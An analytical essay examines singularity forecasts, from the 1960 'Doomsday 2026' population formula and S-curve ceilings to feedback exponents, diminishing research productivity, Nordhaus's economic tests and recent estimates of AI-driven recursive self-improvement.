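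Even this definition allows very different rates of progress. Heylighen estimates that information transmission became about 100 billion times faster in 200 years, as fibre-optic cables replaced letters on horseback. That is one doubling every five and a half years. He also reports that the real price of food fell by 75% in half a century, so the amount of food the same money could buy doubled every twenty-five years. Both food and communication matter in daily life, so it is unclear which series describes progress.

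Health figures have natural units, but the same problem applies to them. If deaths among young children fall from 40 per thousand births to 20 and then to 10, the death rate halves each time, which looks like steady exponential progress. But the number who survive rises from 960 to 980 and then to 990, so the second improvement saves half as many children as the first.

The predicted date of the singularity also depends on the choice of series. Heylighen lists forecasts of 2005 to 2030 from machine intelligence, 2026 from world population, 2045 from Kurzweil's technology trends, and 2052, give or take ten years, from a mixture of population, economic and financial data. The population forecast assumed hyperbolic growth, which ended in the early 1960s as families became smaller. Heylighen suggests that the growth may have shifted from the number of people to "human potential", which he admits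 may be hard to quantify. He may be right, but if proponents can change the measure whenever the old one stops accelerating, no evidence could count against their argument.

The argument predicts a transformation of human life, so it eventually needs a measure of how life changes. Productivity is one such measure, and its record is discouraging for Kurzweil. Fisher and Severini report that productivity growth has slowed in most industrialised countries over the past several decades, while computing became enormously cheaper. Productivity statistics have a serious weakness as a warning sign, though, because they can register a transformation only once it is under way. Measures of inputs and capability, such as computing and test scores, change earlier. Forecasting from them makes sense if someone first shows how much a given gain changes what people produce or how long they live.

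## Fitting a curve and looking for a ceiling

Once someone has chosen a measure, the forecast depends on which curve they fit to its past values. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to world population in a *Science* paper titled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. Their curve became infinite on the date in the title, but it stopped matching the actual population long before then.

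### The population formula of 1960

Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth, because animals compete for food and space. Von Foerster and his colleagues assumed the opposite for people. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might develop better technology and grow faster per head. The three authors fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958:

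N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The power is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a simple hyperbola. The curve's typical error against the 24 estimates was about 7%, a close fit for figures that go back to the Roman Empire.

The date 2026.87 falls in mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who called the exact day a joke. Von Foerster's paper gave an error range of plus or minus five and a half years.

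The population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and the formula implied doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, 2026, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*).

The table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people.

| Year | Formula | Recorded | Error of the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
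| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 3.4 times too high |

Growth rates explain why the formula was first too low and then far too high. It implies a yearly growth rate of 0.99/(2026.87 − t), which is 1.6% in 1963. The actual rate peaked that year at about 2.3%, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. For a while, then, the population grew faster than the formula predicted. As late as 1987, Umpleby published a paper in *Science* called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*.

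But the population growth rate was falling, while the formula required it to rise from 3.7% a year in 2000 to 14% in 2020. The population actually grew by about 1.2% a year over that period.

The year the fit broke depends on whether one compares growth rates or totals. The formula's growth rate overtook the real one in the mid-1970s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the visible divergence to the late 1970s. The real total took longer to fall behind because it had been above the formula's. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter only around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the population still above the formula's prediction in 1994.

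The formula stopped fitting because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK attributes this to easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the growth of cities. Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people's choice to have fewer children. The formula did leave this out, but the 1960 paper also proposed halving the birth rate, and the world's birth rate is now less than half its 1960 level.

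### What the missed date refutes

The forecast by von Foerster and his colleagues was conditional. They wrote that population would approach infinity if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years, and it did not keep growing that way.

The date alone is weak evidence against the formula, because the error range runs to 2032. The population figures are much stronger evidence. If we move the date when population becomes infinite to the end of that range and keep the formula's other numbers, it gives 33 billion people for November 2026, while Pulse Nigeria's *Scientists predicted the world would end today, November 13, 2026* (2026) puts the actual number at about 8.3 billion.

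The error range was also much too narrow for a forecast. It described how precisely the 24 estimates fixed the date if the formula kept working, and it left out the chance that people would start to behave differently. The authors took comfort in having to extend their two-thousand-year record by only 69 years from 1958, or 4%, but over those years the formula took the population from three billion to infinity.

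Population may still have grown hyperbolically in the past. The physicist Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N against time, where N is population, because a hyperbola then becomes a straight line that falls to zero on the date when N would become infinite. He found that the data followed such a line from about 1800, with zero at 2030, but rose above it after 2000, meaning that population was smaller than the hyperbola predicted.

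Yakovenko's choice of axis makes the fit look better than it is. Large populations lie close to zero on his chart, so large errors in them look small. His formula for 1700 to 2000 gives a population of 8.5 billion in 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.2 billion. The actual population was probably below his curve well before then.

Several other dates at which growth becomes infinite also fit the older data. *Hominid evolution* (2010) uses a hyperbola that becomes infinite around 2040 and agrees well with the data before 2000. *End of the world in 2026?* raises the power in the formula from 0.99 to 1.17 and gets a reasonable fit with a date around 2100. So even if we assume hyperbolic growth, the past data are consistent with dates more than seventy years apart.

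Yakovenko then replaced the hyperbola with a curve that has a peak:

N = 2.63 × 10¹¹ / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

The added 32² stops the denominator from reaching zero, so the modelled population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then falls. The United Nations expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The current estimate of 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's peak, though he used World Bank figures, which run slightly lower than the UN's. He also organised a Vienna conference for 12 and 13 November 2026. Complexity Science Hub's *13 November 2026 Doomsday Conference* announcement lists "the necessity of shifting the doomsday from time to time" among its topics.

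There is also a mathematical reason to distrust a hyperbola near the date when it becomes infinite. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the curve from a more general equation, in which feedback of strength K multiplies the growth rate per head of a population y by e^(Ky). The hyperbola appears only after one replaces e^(Ky) with 1 + Ky. The two differ by less than 1% when Ky is 0.1, but when Ky is 2, e^(Ky) is about 7.4 and 1 + Ky is only 3. Since y grows without limit as the infinite date approaches, the approximation fails near that date.

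### What forecasters mean by an infinite value

Economic output has a similar history. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) describes world output from the year 1 to 1973 as inversely proportional to the square of the remaining time, which makes it grow more steeply than a simple hyperbola. On such a curve, output quadruples whenever the remaining time halves.

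David Roodman, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a model of this kind in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). He used estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his equation, growth tends to speed up as output rises, but random shocks push it above or below that tendency. Because these shocks can bring later growth forward or delay it, the model gives a range of dates for infinite output. The median is 2047, though some simulated paths reach it years earlier and others decades later.

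Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable in the long run than models of steady growth suggest. He did not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that production can use up, explosive growth could turn into collapse. He also noted that growth since the 1970s had been slower than his model predicted, just as population growth had been slower than the 1960 formula required.

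Other writers treat an infinite value as a sign of a coming change in how the system grows. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote that singularities "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition". Heylighen extends a hyperbolic model of innovation to about 2040, when he expects a "global brain", a worldwide web intelligent enough to act as a brain for humanity.

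Because the formula cannot hold forever, it is sensible to read an infinite value as a sign that the trend will change, but this tells us little about when or how. Population growth began to slow in the 1960s, about sixty years before the date when the formula gives an infinite population. An infinite value gives no reason to expect a transformation rather than a levelling off.

### Modis and Kurzweil on S-curves

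Modis argues that natural growth follows S-shaped logistic curves, which eventually level off, because its speed depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. In his view, an exponential trend is the early stage of such a curve.

Modis used this idea to estimate how much growth was left at Kurzweil's "knee", the place where an exponential curve seems to turn sharply upwards. Since exponential curves have no such place, he redefined the knee as the time when a process that still looks exponential begins to affect society seriously. He then looked for the knee in three cases:

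- **US oil.** He put the knee in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport. Cumulative production was then about 7% of the ceiling of his fitted S-curve, which left the ceiling 14 times higher.
- **World population.** He put the knee at about 8% of the ceiling.
- **Transistors per microprocessor.** He expected at most three more doublings, or a factor of eight, which put the level at the time at about 12.5% of the ceiling.

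He used these cases and a calculation of when an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential to conclude that growth past the knee is about tenfold. That would be too little for a singularity.

This is a weak basis for a general rule. Modis put oil at 7% of its ceiling, but he took that ceiling from the S-curve he was arguing for. Computing has also outgrown his limit. Its price-performance doubled every sixteen months on average from 2005 to 2023. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about four and a half years, and it would have grown roughly 300-fold in the eleven years after Modis published his chapter in 2012. Modis could answer that computing had not yet reached its knee in 2012, but his definition is so loose that he could give that answer at any date.

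In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil wrote that his book already made the point about S-curves, and repeated that new paradigms replace exhausted ones. He dismissed most of Modis's examples, including car accidents, nuclear power and economic output, because they are not information technologies. He also rejected the transistor count because it belongs to a single paradigm.

Modis had anticipated the point about paradigms. He holds that a series of small S-curves adds up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. In his scheme, the small curves last longest near the middle of the large one and get shorter again towards its end. He applied this to Microsoft Windows. The time between versions had been getting shorter since Windows XP, and he estimated that the technology would be 69% to 80% exhausted by 2012.

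Kurzweil and Modis interpret the quicker replacement of S-curves in opposite ways. In Kurzweil's view, as Fisher and Severini describe it, each S-curve is steeper than the last, and quicker replacement means faster progress. For Modis, it can mean that the whole series is running out. The size of the steps can help to separate the two readings, because in Modis's scheme the later steps also get smaller. Computing does not look exhausted on this test, because as long as price-performance keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as all the earlier ones combined. But the test covers only the past, and the next paradigm could still bring smaller gains.

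It is easy to mistake a temporary lull for a ceiling, as Modis himself did. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and concluded that the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population. Use later rose to about 92%.

Modis allowed for a second S-curve after a decade of slow growth. That makes his error more forgivable, but it also brings him close to Kurzweil's position, because a ceiling does not limit the long-run trend if a new phase of growth can lift it. Kurzweil himself objected that the example used the wrong measure, internet users, since the number of people doing anything is bound to level off.

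S-curves can also work well. Modis fitted one to the share of US deaths caused by AIDS, using data up to 1988, when some forecasters feared a catastrophe. The curve levelled off at 2.3% of all deaths, and data for the next ten years confirmed that growth was nearly complete by 1995. It is hard to know in advance whether a fitted ceiling will turn out like the one for AIDS or the one for the internet.

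### When a ceiling becomes visible

A short calculation shows why early data cannot settle the question. Let x be the level of a logistic curve with ceiling K, and let E be the level of the matching exponential, the one that the logistic curve follows at the start. The two are related by

x = K/(1 + K/E)

When E is tiny compared with K, the fraction K/E is huge and x almost equals E. Rearranging the equation gives

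x = E(1 − x/K)

so the logistic curve falls below the exponential by the fraction x/K. At 1% of the ceiling it is 1% lower, and at half the ceiling it is 50% lower. The percentage growth rate falls by the same fraction, so looking at growth rates instead of levels does not avoid the problem.

If measurements can be wrong by 20%, the bend stays hidden until x reaches about a fifth of the ceiling, when only a fivefold increase remains. With errors of 5%, the bend appears at a twentieth of the ceiling. If measurements accurate to within 20% show no bend, the ceiling is probably more than five times the present level, but the data would look the same whether it was ten times higher or a million times higher.

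The bend in a logistic curve also appears late. The curve takes only two of its original doubling times to rise from a fifth of its ceiling to half of it, after which the yearly gains shrink. If the doubling time were sixteen months, as for computing, that rise would take less than three years.

Averaging many real measurements reduces random error, which makes a smaller bend detectable than this calculation assumes. But an analyst doesn't know the matching exponential in advance and has to fit it to the same data, where a slightly lower growth rate can hide part of the bend. Modis's oil example comes close to the 20% figure. An exponential fitted cumulative US production about as well as an S-curve did until 1951, when production had reached about that share of the fitted ceiling.

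In the next example, a technology starts at a level of 1 and at first doubles every two years. The four columns show its level with three different ceilings and with no ceiling.

| Year | Ceiling of 160 | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.90 | 3.98 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 8 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 10 | 26.7 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 32 |
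| 20 | 138 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 159 | 970 | 7,662 | 32,768 |

In year 10, an analyst whose measurements can be wrong by 20% cannot tell these four cases apart. By year 20, the highest figure is more than seven times the lowest, and by year 30 it is about 200 times the lowest.

Suppose the transformation begins when the technology reaches 500. This happens around year 18 with either no ceiling or a ceiling of 10,000. A ceiling of 1,000 delays it to year 20, and a ceiling of 160 prevents it. A ceiling far above the threshold hardly affects the date. This helps Kurzweil, whose forecast does not need endless growth. In his reply to Modis, he accepted that physics limits computing but calculated that a trillions-fold improvement was still possible. In a comment printed beside Kurzweil's, Vinge wrote that the critical question is what level of computing and software would be enough, and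 whether progress will reach it.

Modis got different ceilings for world population when he fitted S-curves to different periods. His curve for 1900 to 2009 has a ceiling of roughly 9 billion people. His curve for the past two thousand years, fitted to data in fifty-year steps, has a ceiling of 1,750 billion, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. He also wrote that the population had reached 23% of that higher ceiling, which would put the ceiling at about 26 billion, so one of his two figures must be wrong. Both are much higher than 9 billion, because the slowdown of the late twentieth century does not show up in fifty-year steps.

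Better statistics help once a curve has begun to bend. Kurzweil had judged his exponential curve for US economic output by its correlation with the data, which was close to perfect. Modis objected that two straight lines with very different slopes also correlate perfectly. He compared the errors instead, using a measure on which lower is better, and got 1,112 for a logistic curve and 3,250 for an exponential. Part of the logistic curve's advantage is automatic, because an exponential is a logistic curve with an infinitely high ceiling, so the best logistic curve can never fit worse. A threefold difference is still good evidence that growth had slowed, but weaker evidence for the ceiling Modis fitted.

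To find a ceiling before the curve bends, forecasters need to know what drives the growth and what could stop it. For world population, that meant studying why couples were having fewer children while the total was still higher than the 1960 formula predicted.

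## Testing whether progress speeds up further progress

Better tools help people make the next tools, but the next improvement may be harder to find than the last. Growth speeds up only if the first effect is stronger than the second. The feedback exponent expresses the balance between them.

### The feedback exponent

Write A for the level of technology, and suppose that the speed of its growth depends only on the level it has already reached:

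dA/dt = cA^p

Here c is a constant and p is the feedback exponent. When A doubles, its speed of growth becomes 2^p times as high. But the next doubling also has to add twice as much as the last one did, so it takes 2^(1 − p) times as long. There are three cases:

- If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. Growth is slower than exponential, although it never stops.
- If p equals 1, every doubling takes equally long, and growth is exponential.
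- If p is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. The doubling times add up to a finite number of years, after which A is infinite.

To find how many years, choose units in which A starts at 1, so that c equals the starting growth rate g. When p is above 1, the quantity A^(1 − p) shrinks towards zero as A grows. Its rate of change is

(1 − p)A^(−p) × dA/dt = −(p − 1)g

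which is constant. So A^(1 − p) falls in a straight line from 1 and reaches zero, where A is infinite, at

t* = 1/((p − 1)g)

The table shows what happens when growth starts at 3% a year.

| Exponent p | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Level after 30 years | Infinite value in year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 2.1 | never |
| 1 | the same | 2.5 | never |
| 1.1 | 7% shorter | 2.6 | 333 |
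| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 | 67 |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 10 | 33 |

After 30 years, an exponent of 1.1 gives a level only 4% higher than an exponent of 1, so the two would be hard to distinguish by measuring A alone. With an exponent only slightly above 1, A would also take centuries to become infinite. A forecast for this century would need evidence that the exponent is well above 1 or that growth is already much faster than 3% a year.

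Changing the scale on which A is measured changes the exponent but not t*, the date at which A becomes infinite. If engineers report A² instead of A, the growth rate doubles and the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1 is halved, so t* stays the same.

### Kurzweil's equations and Moravec's

Kurzweil put the feedback into equations in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote V for computing speed per unit of cost and W for the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to speed:

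V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. This is the case p = 1, so knowledge and computing speed both grow exponentially at a constant rate.

To get a rising growth rate, Kurzweil added the resources N that people spend on computing. He assumed that N grows exponentially, as c₃e^(c₄t), and that knowledge grows in proportion to N times V. The growth rate of knowledge is then c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which rises exponentially. This produces the double exponential growth he saw in his chart of 49 machines.

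In this model, the growth rate rises because spending rises, not because computers improve. Kurzweil expected spending to rise because people put more money into a technology as it becomes more effective, but in his equations spending grows over time regardless of how much computers improve. If spending levelled off, growth would return to a constant rate. Spending on computing has to level off eventually relative to the economy, because it cannot exceed the economy's total output.

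Kurzweil also considered exponents above 1 and noted that even dW/dt = W² gives an infinite value at a finite date. He rejected this case because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the trends fitted a double exponential. The first reason rules out reaching infinity, but not following such a curve for a long way. The second has weakened since 2005, because the price-performance of computers has grown at a roughly constant rate.

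In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar loop to derive a finite date at which computing speed becomes infinite. He assumed that each addition to knowledge (W) multiplies computing speed (V), so that V = e^W. When people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers produce the knowledge, dW/dt = V, so dV/dt = V², an exponent of 2. In the version Moravec considered most realistic, people continue at a steady pace and computers gradually overtake them, so growth looks exponential for a long time before it shifts to the faster form.

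Kurzweil and Moravec disagreed about how much extra knowledge (W) adds to computing speed (V). Kurzweil called his assumption conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better algorithm that each double speed together make a computer four times as fast. Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic". He wrote that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and that searching through more knowledge may take more computing. When he tried weaker assumptions, V = W² still made speed infinite at a finite date, but V = W gave only exponential growth. Neither man measured the relationship or included in his equations the chance that new knowledge gets harder to find.

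Kendiukhov applied the same idea to AI. In his model, AI improves exponentially while people design it. Once it matches its designers, it takes over the design work and the exponent becomes 2. For illustration, he assumed that AI doubles in ability every 18 months and that people start 100 times ahead. AI then catches up in about ten years, and its ability becomes infinite 2.2 years later. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the second stage would take 22 years.

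He also pointed out that the growth rate before the takeover does not determine the exponent afterwards, because any exponent can fit the earlier record if the constant is chosen to match. A century of progress by human engineers is therefore weak evidence about how fast machines would improve themselves. It can still show how quickly research gets harder, a problem that both human and machine researchers have to overcome.

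### How fast research gets harder

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much growth a given amount of research produces. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

If a fixed number of researchers could keep technology growing exponentially, research productivity would stay constant. For the United States economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth by total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the earnings of highly educated workers.

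Bloom and colleagues found that research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Productivity halved about every 13 years, so the economy has to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. Moore's law continued, but doubling the density of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They kept the chip figure when they published the study in a journal in 2020.

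Research productivity rose in some cases, at least for a time. In cancer research, the years of life saved per clinical trial rose until the mid-1980s and then fell steeply, and one of the two measures for cotton improved throughout. But productivity fell in nearly all the other cases, and in more than 85% of the firms the economists examined.

A defender of Kurzweil could reply that new paradigms restore the pace as old ones are exhausted. Bloom and colleagues considered a similar objection, that growth might come from new kinds of product while research on each existing kind gets harder. In that case, research productivity should have held steady across the whole economy, which includes steam power, electricity and semiconductors, but it fell 41-fold. This fall is a serious problem for the general form of Kurzweil's law and a smaller one for the claim about computing.

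The economists' figures can be turned into feedback exponents. In one of their equations, growth slows as technology advances:

(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β) × S

S is the number of researchers, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly research gets harder. If S stays fixed, dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 − β), so the feedback exponent is 1 − β. Each time A doubles, S must grow by a factor of 2^β to keep A's growth rate the same. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their values of β.

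| Case | Years for research productivity to halve | β | Exponent with fixed research effort | Effort needed after each doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US economy | 13 | 3.4 | −2.4 | 10.6 times |
| Chips (Moore's law) | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.15 times |
| Soybean yields (second measure) | 16 | 3.8 | −2.8 | 13.9 times |
| Firms' sales over three decades | 6 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 times |

Chips have the least severe diminishing returns in the study, although their research productivity fell faster than the economy's. This is because the fall was spread over many more doublings. Chip density was growing by 35% a year, while the economy's productivity grew by about 1.5% a year and took about 46 years to double. Comparisons of β across rows need to account for the fact that doubling chip density is a very different achievement from doubling the economy's productivity.

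All four exponents are below 1. With a fixed number of researchers, even chip density would have grown more slowly than exponentially. It grew exponentially because research effort also grew, by about 7% a year. Kurzweil's argument allows for this, but the growth then depends on the number of researchers, which cannot rise 7% a year forever if they are all human.

*Draft for comment*, an essay on the Bloom study, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone does not imply stagnation. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) adds that progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people work in parallel and spared them from repeating what others had done. So a speedup in calendar time does not prove that research got easier.

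### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves raised a related objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). In a passage that Walsh quotes, they argued that scientists need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories as they study natural systems in greater depth. They called this the "complexity brake" and thought it would slow progress towards understanding the mind.

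According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build an equivalent from scratch. Copying a brain from scans still requires knowing how its parts behave. The article concluded that, because of the brake, neither brain science nor AI research was speeding up enough for any of the three to succeed by 2045.

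AI Impacts replies that the argument does not measure how much work remains or how fast researchers are getting through it. Even if much remains and progress is slow, they may still finish in time. Allen's judgement of AI research also looks worse now, because the length of task that AI models can complete has since been doubling every few months, mostly without a detailed theory of the brain.

Kurzweil (2020) partly answered the brake argument in an essay in *celebrating*, a collection of his older essays. He wrote that a new theory can reduce complexity by tying together ideas that seemed unrelated, but he accepted that greater order generally brings greater complexity. The fall in research productivity is the closest thing to a measurement of the brake. In chip-making, research productivity fell by about 7% a year, which growing research teams could make up for.

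Walsh's own objection is stronger than diminishing returns in Bloom's sense. He imagined an AI system in which each generation improves by half as much as the last. If the system starts at 100 and first gains 50, it reaches 150, then 175, then 187.5, but never passes 200. In Bloom's equation, an exponent below 1 slows growth but sets no ceiling. Walsh chose the halving as an example and gave no evidence that AI improves this way.

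Walsh also argued that being good at a task is different from being able to get better at it. In a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers had argued that if people produced a human-level AI by machine learning, they could soon improve the learning algorithm and so produce something more intelligent than any person. Walsh replied that progress in learning algorithms had been neither especially fast nor easy. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but this had not improved deep learning itself. People had made all the improvements to its algorithms.

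That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it does not apply to systems that write software and run experiments, because those tasks are part of AI research. Feedback can also occur without an AI rewriting itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a process spread across AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, in which the improvements from one round make the next round more productive.

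### Nordhaus's tests of the economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. He started from the observation that cheap computing does not by itself make an economy grow fast. People still need physical goods such as food, and producing goods takes labour, energy and materials, so the effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace them.

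The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. In Nordhaus's simplest model, an economy uses labour, which grows slowly, and information capital, which improves quickly. If the elasticity is below 1, information capital is a poor substitute for labour, and slow labour growth eventually limits economic growth however good computers become. If it is above 1, information capital accounts for a growing share of production. Because the economy also produces information capital, growth then speeds up without limit.

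Nordhaus simulated an economy with constant labour, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post, points out that growth in this model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The model's machines therefore produce more machines but don't speed up invention, which is a different loop from the one in Kurzweil's argument. When information capital dominates, its growth rate rises exponentially, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, so output stays finite at every date. Nordhaus counted growth above 20% a year as the singularity.

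He made six tests, mostly with United States data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elasticity between labour and capital above 1 | Close to 1, and hard to distinguish from it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rising | Peaked in the 1950s; about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
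| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | Slowly falling overall | Negative |
| Information capital's share of all capital rising | Rising, though not for computers in the latest period | Positive |
| Hidden productivity gains outside information technology | No broad sign of them | Negative |

In his simulation, growth takes off when capital receives about 80% of income. He extended the trends from the two positive tests to see when each would reach that percentage. Capital's share of income would reach it around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to make up about 80% of all capital.

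The negative results are good evidence that computers had not started an economic explosion by 2015. The dates are much weaker evidence. Nordhaus projected them by extending steady trends, but capital's share does not rise at a steady rate in his model, so the date could come sooner if the model were right. His elasticities also describe equipment that still needed people to run it. Nordhaus published the study in 2021, before most of the recent progress in AI.

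Nordhaus also tested demand, using spending on 89 categories of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending. People buy more of a product as it gets cheaper, but not enough to maintain its share. Growth then depends more on products that improve slowly. So far the effect has been tiny, about 0.1 percentage points a year.

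### When machines do the research

The evidence on diminishing returns is about human researchers, whose number does not automatically rise when technology improves. But if AI could do research, each improvement would make the AI researchers better and let more of them run on the same computers.

Bloom's equation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose research effort S grows in proportion to A^s, where s measures how strongly better technology increases research effort. The feedback exponent is then

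p = 1 − β + s

and growth is faster than exponential if s is larger than β. With the chip figure of 0.2, each doubling of technology would only have to raise research effort by more than 15%. With the figure for the whole economy, it would have to raise research effort more than tenfold. Both numbers are illustrations, because neither value of β comes from AI research.

This calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, but some researchers may duplicate each other's work, and some steps have to wait for others. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Phil Trammell's July 2026 report for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If twice the effort raised the pace by only 41%, s would count for half as much in the formula. *Lossy self-improvement*, a blog post,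 predicts that AI labs will see more repetition and waste as they put more AI agents to work. It also predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight, but that large social changes will still come within a few years.

Waiting for experiments could also limit the speedup. If a research project takes five weeks of thinking and programming and five weeks of running experiments, AI that did the thinking and programming instantly would only halve the total time. To gain more, AI would also have to run the experiments faster or choose them well enough to need fewer.

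Nordhaus was less worried about energy and raw materials. He calculated that the energy needed for one computer operation had fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. He also used aircraft pilots to show why the last step of automation matters most. Reducing the crew from two pilots to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but once an aircraft needs no pilot, output no longer depends on the number of pilots.

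*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors and two loops that can offset diminishing returns. In the technological loop, progress in one sector speeds up research in others. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are stronger than diminishing returns.

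A simple simulation based on recent trends in AI produced a singularity within six years, assuming full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors. Bottlenecks did not change this result as long as automation of the remaining tasks advanced fast enough. The six years don't include the time needed to fully automate software research.

### Estimates for today's AI

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough now. They modeled AI progress as a network of causes. For example, better AI might speed up research, which then makes AI better. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in the effect for a 1% change in the cause. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

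The simple equation for AI researchers shows why we multiply the two effects. Suppose a 1% improvement in AI raises research effort by 0.5%, and 1% more research effort can sustain the same growth rate at a 1% higher level of technology. The product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so each improvement produces only half the extra effort needed to maintain the growth rate, and growth slows unless people add the rest. Growth stays exponential if the product is 1 and accelerates if it is higher.

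Cunningham and colleagues calculated from existing data that the loops are "not currently strong enough to generate a self-sustaining acceleration", though they seem to be getting stronger. This is consistent with the six-year simulation, which starts from full automation of software research. Basil Halperin is an author of both papers.

Two researchers behind the feedback estimate warned against relying on it too much. In a research note (METR, 2026), they described the paper's calibration, the choice of numbers for its model, as "very loose" and a first draft. They were least certain about how much improvements in AI speed up researchers' discovery of better algorithms, which is the link that matters most to the argument. They listed reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and the possibility that AI gets better at AI research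 without getting better at much else. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and concluded that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

People also disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. It can mean any feedback from AI to AI development, feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, or AI that improves itself without people. METR's note gives examples of all three uses. Someone who says that recursive self-improvement has begun may be right in the first sense even if the feedback exponent is still well below 1.

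The speedup in AI progress in 2024 does not establish whether progress speeds up further progress. If the exponent were above 1, each doubling would take less time than the last, but the data show only one clear increase in pace. Much higher spending on computing and the introduction of reasoning models could also have contributed to that increase. To measure the feedback, researchers have to separate it from the effects of extra money and from good ideas that people would have had anyway.

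Much of the information that outside researchers need is inside the AI companies, so they depend partly on figures that the companies choose to publish about themselves. METR's note says the companies have published useful data on how AI affects their research but could release many more facts, and the economists list the ones they want in their paper. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick saw some marketing as well as sincere belief in Anthropic's claims about AI-driven productivity. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, named data and computing as bottlenecks.

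*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a larger role for AI in a laboratory's work does not by itself show a sustained process of improvement. If AI writes most of a company's code but people still take just as long to choose and check experiments, new models may arrive no sooner.

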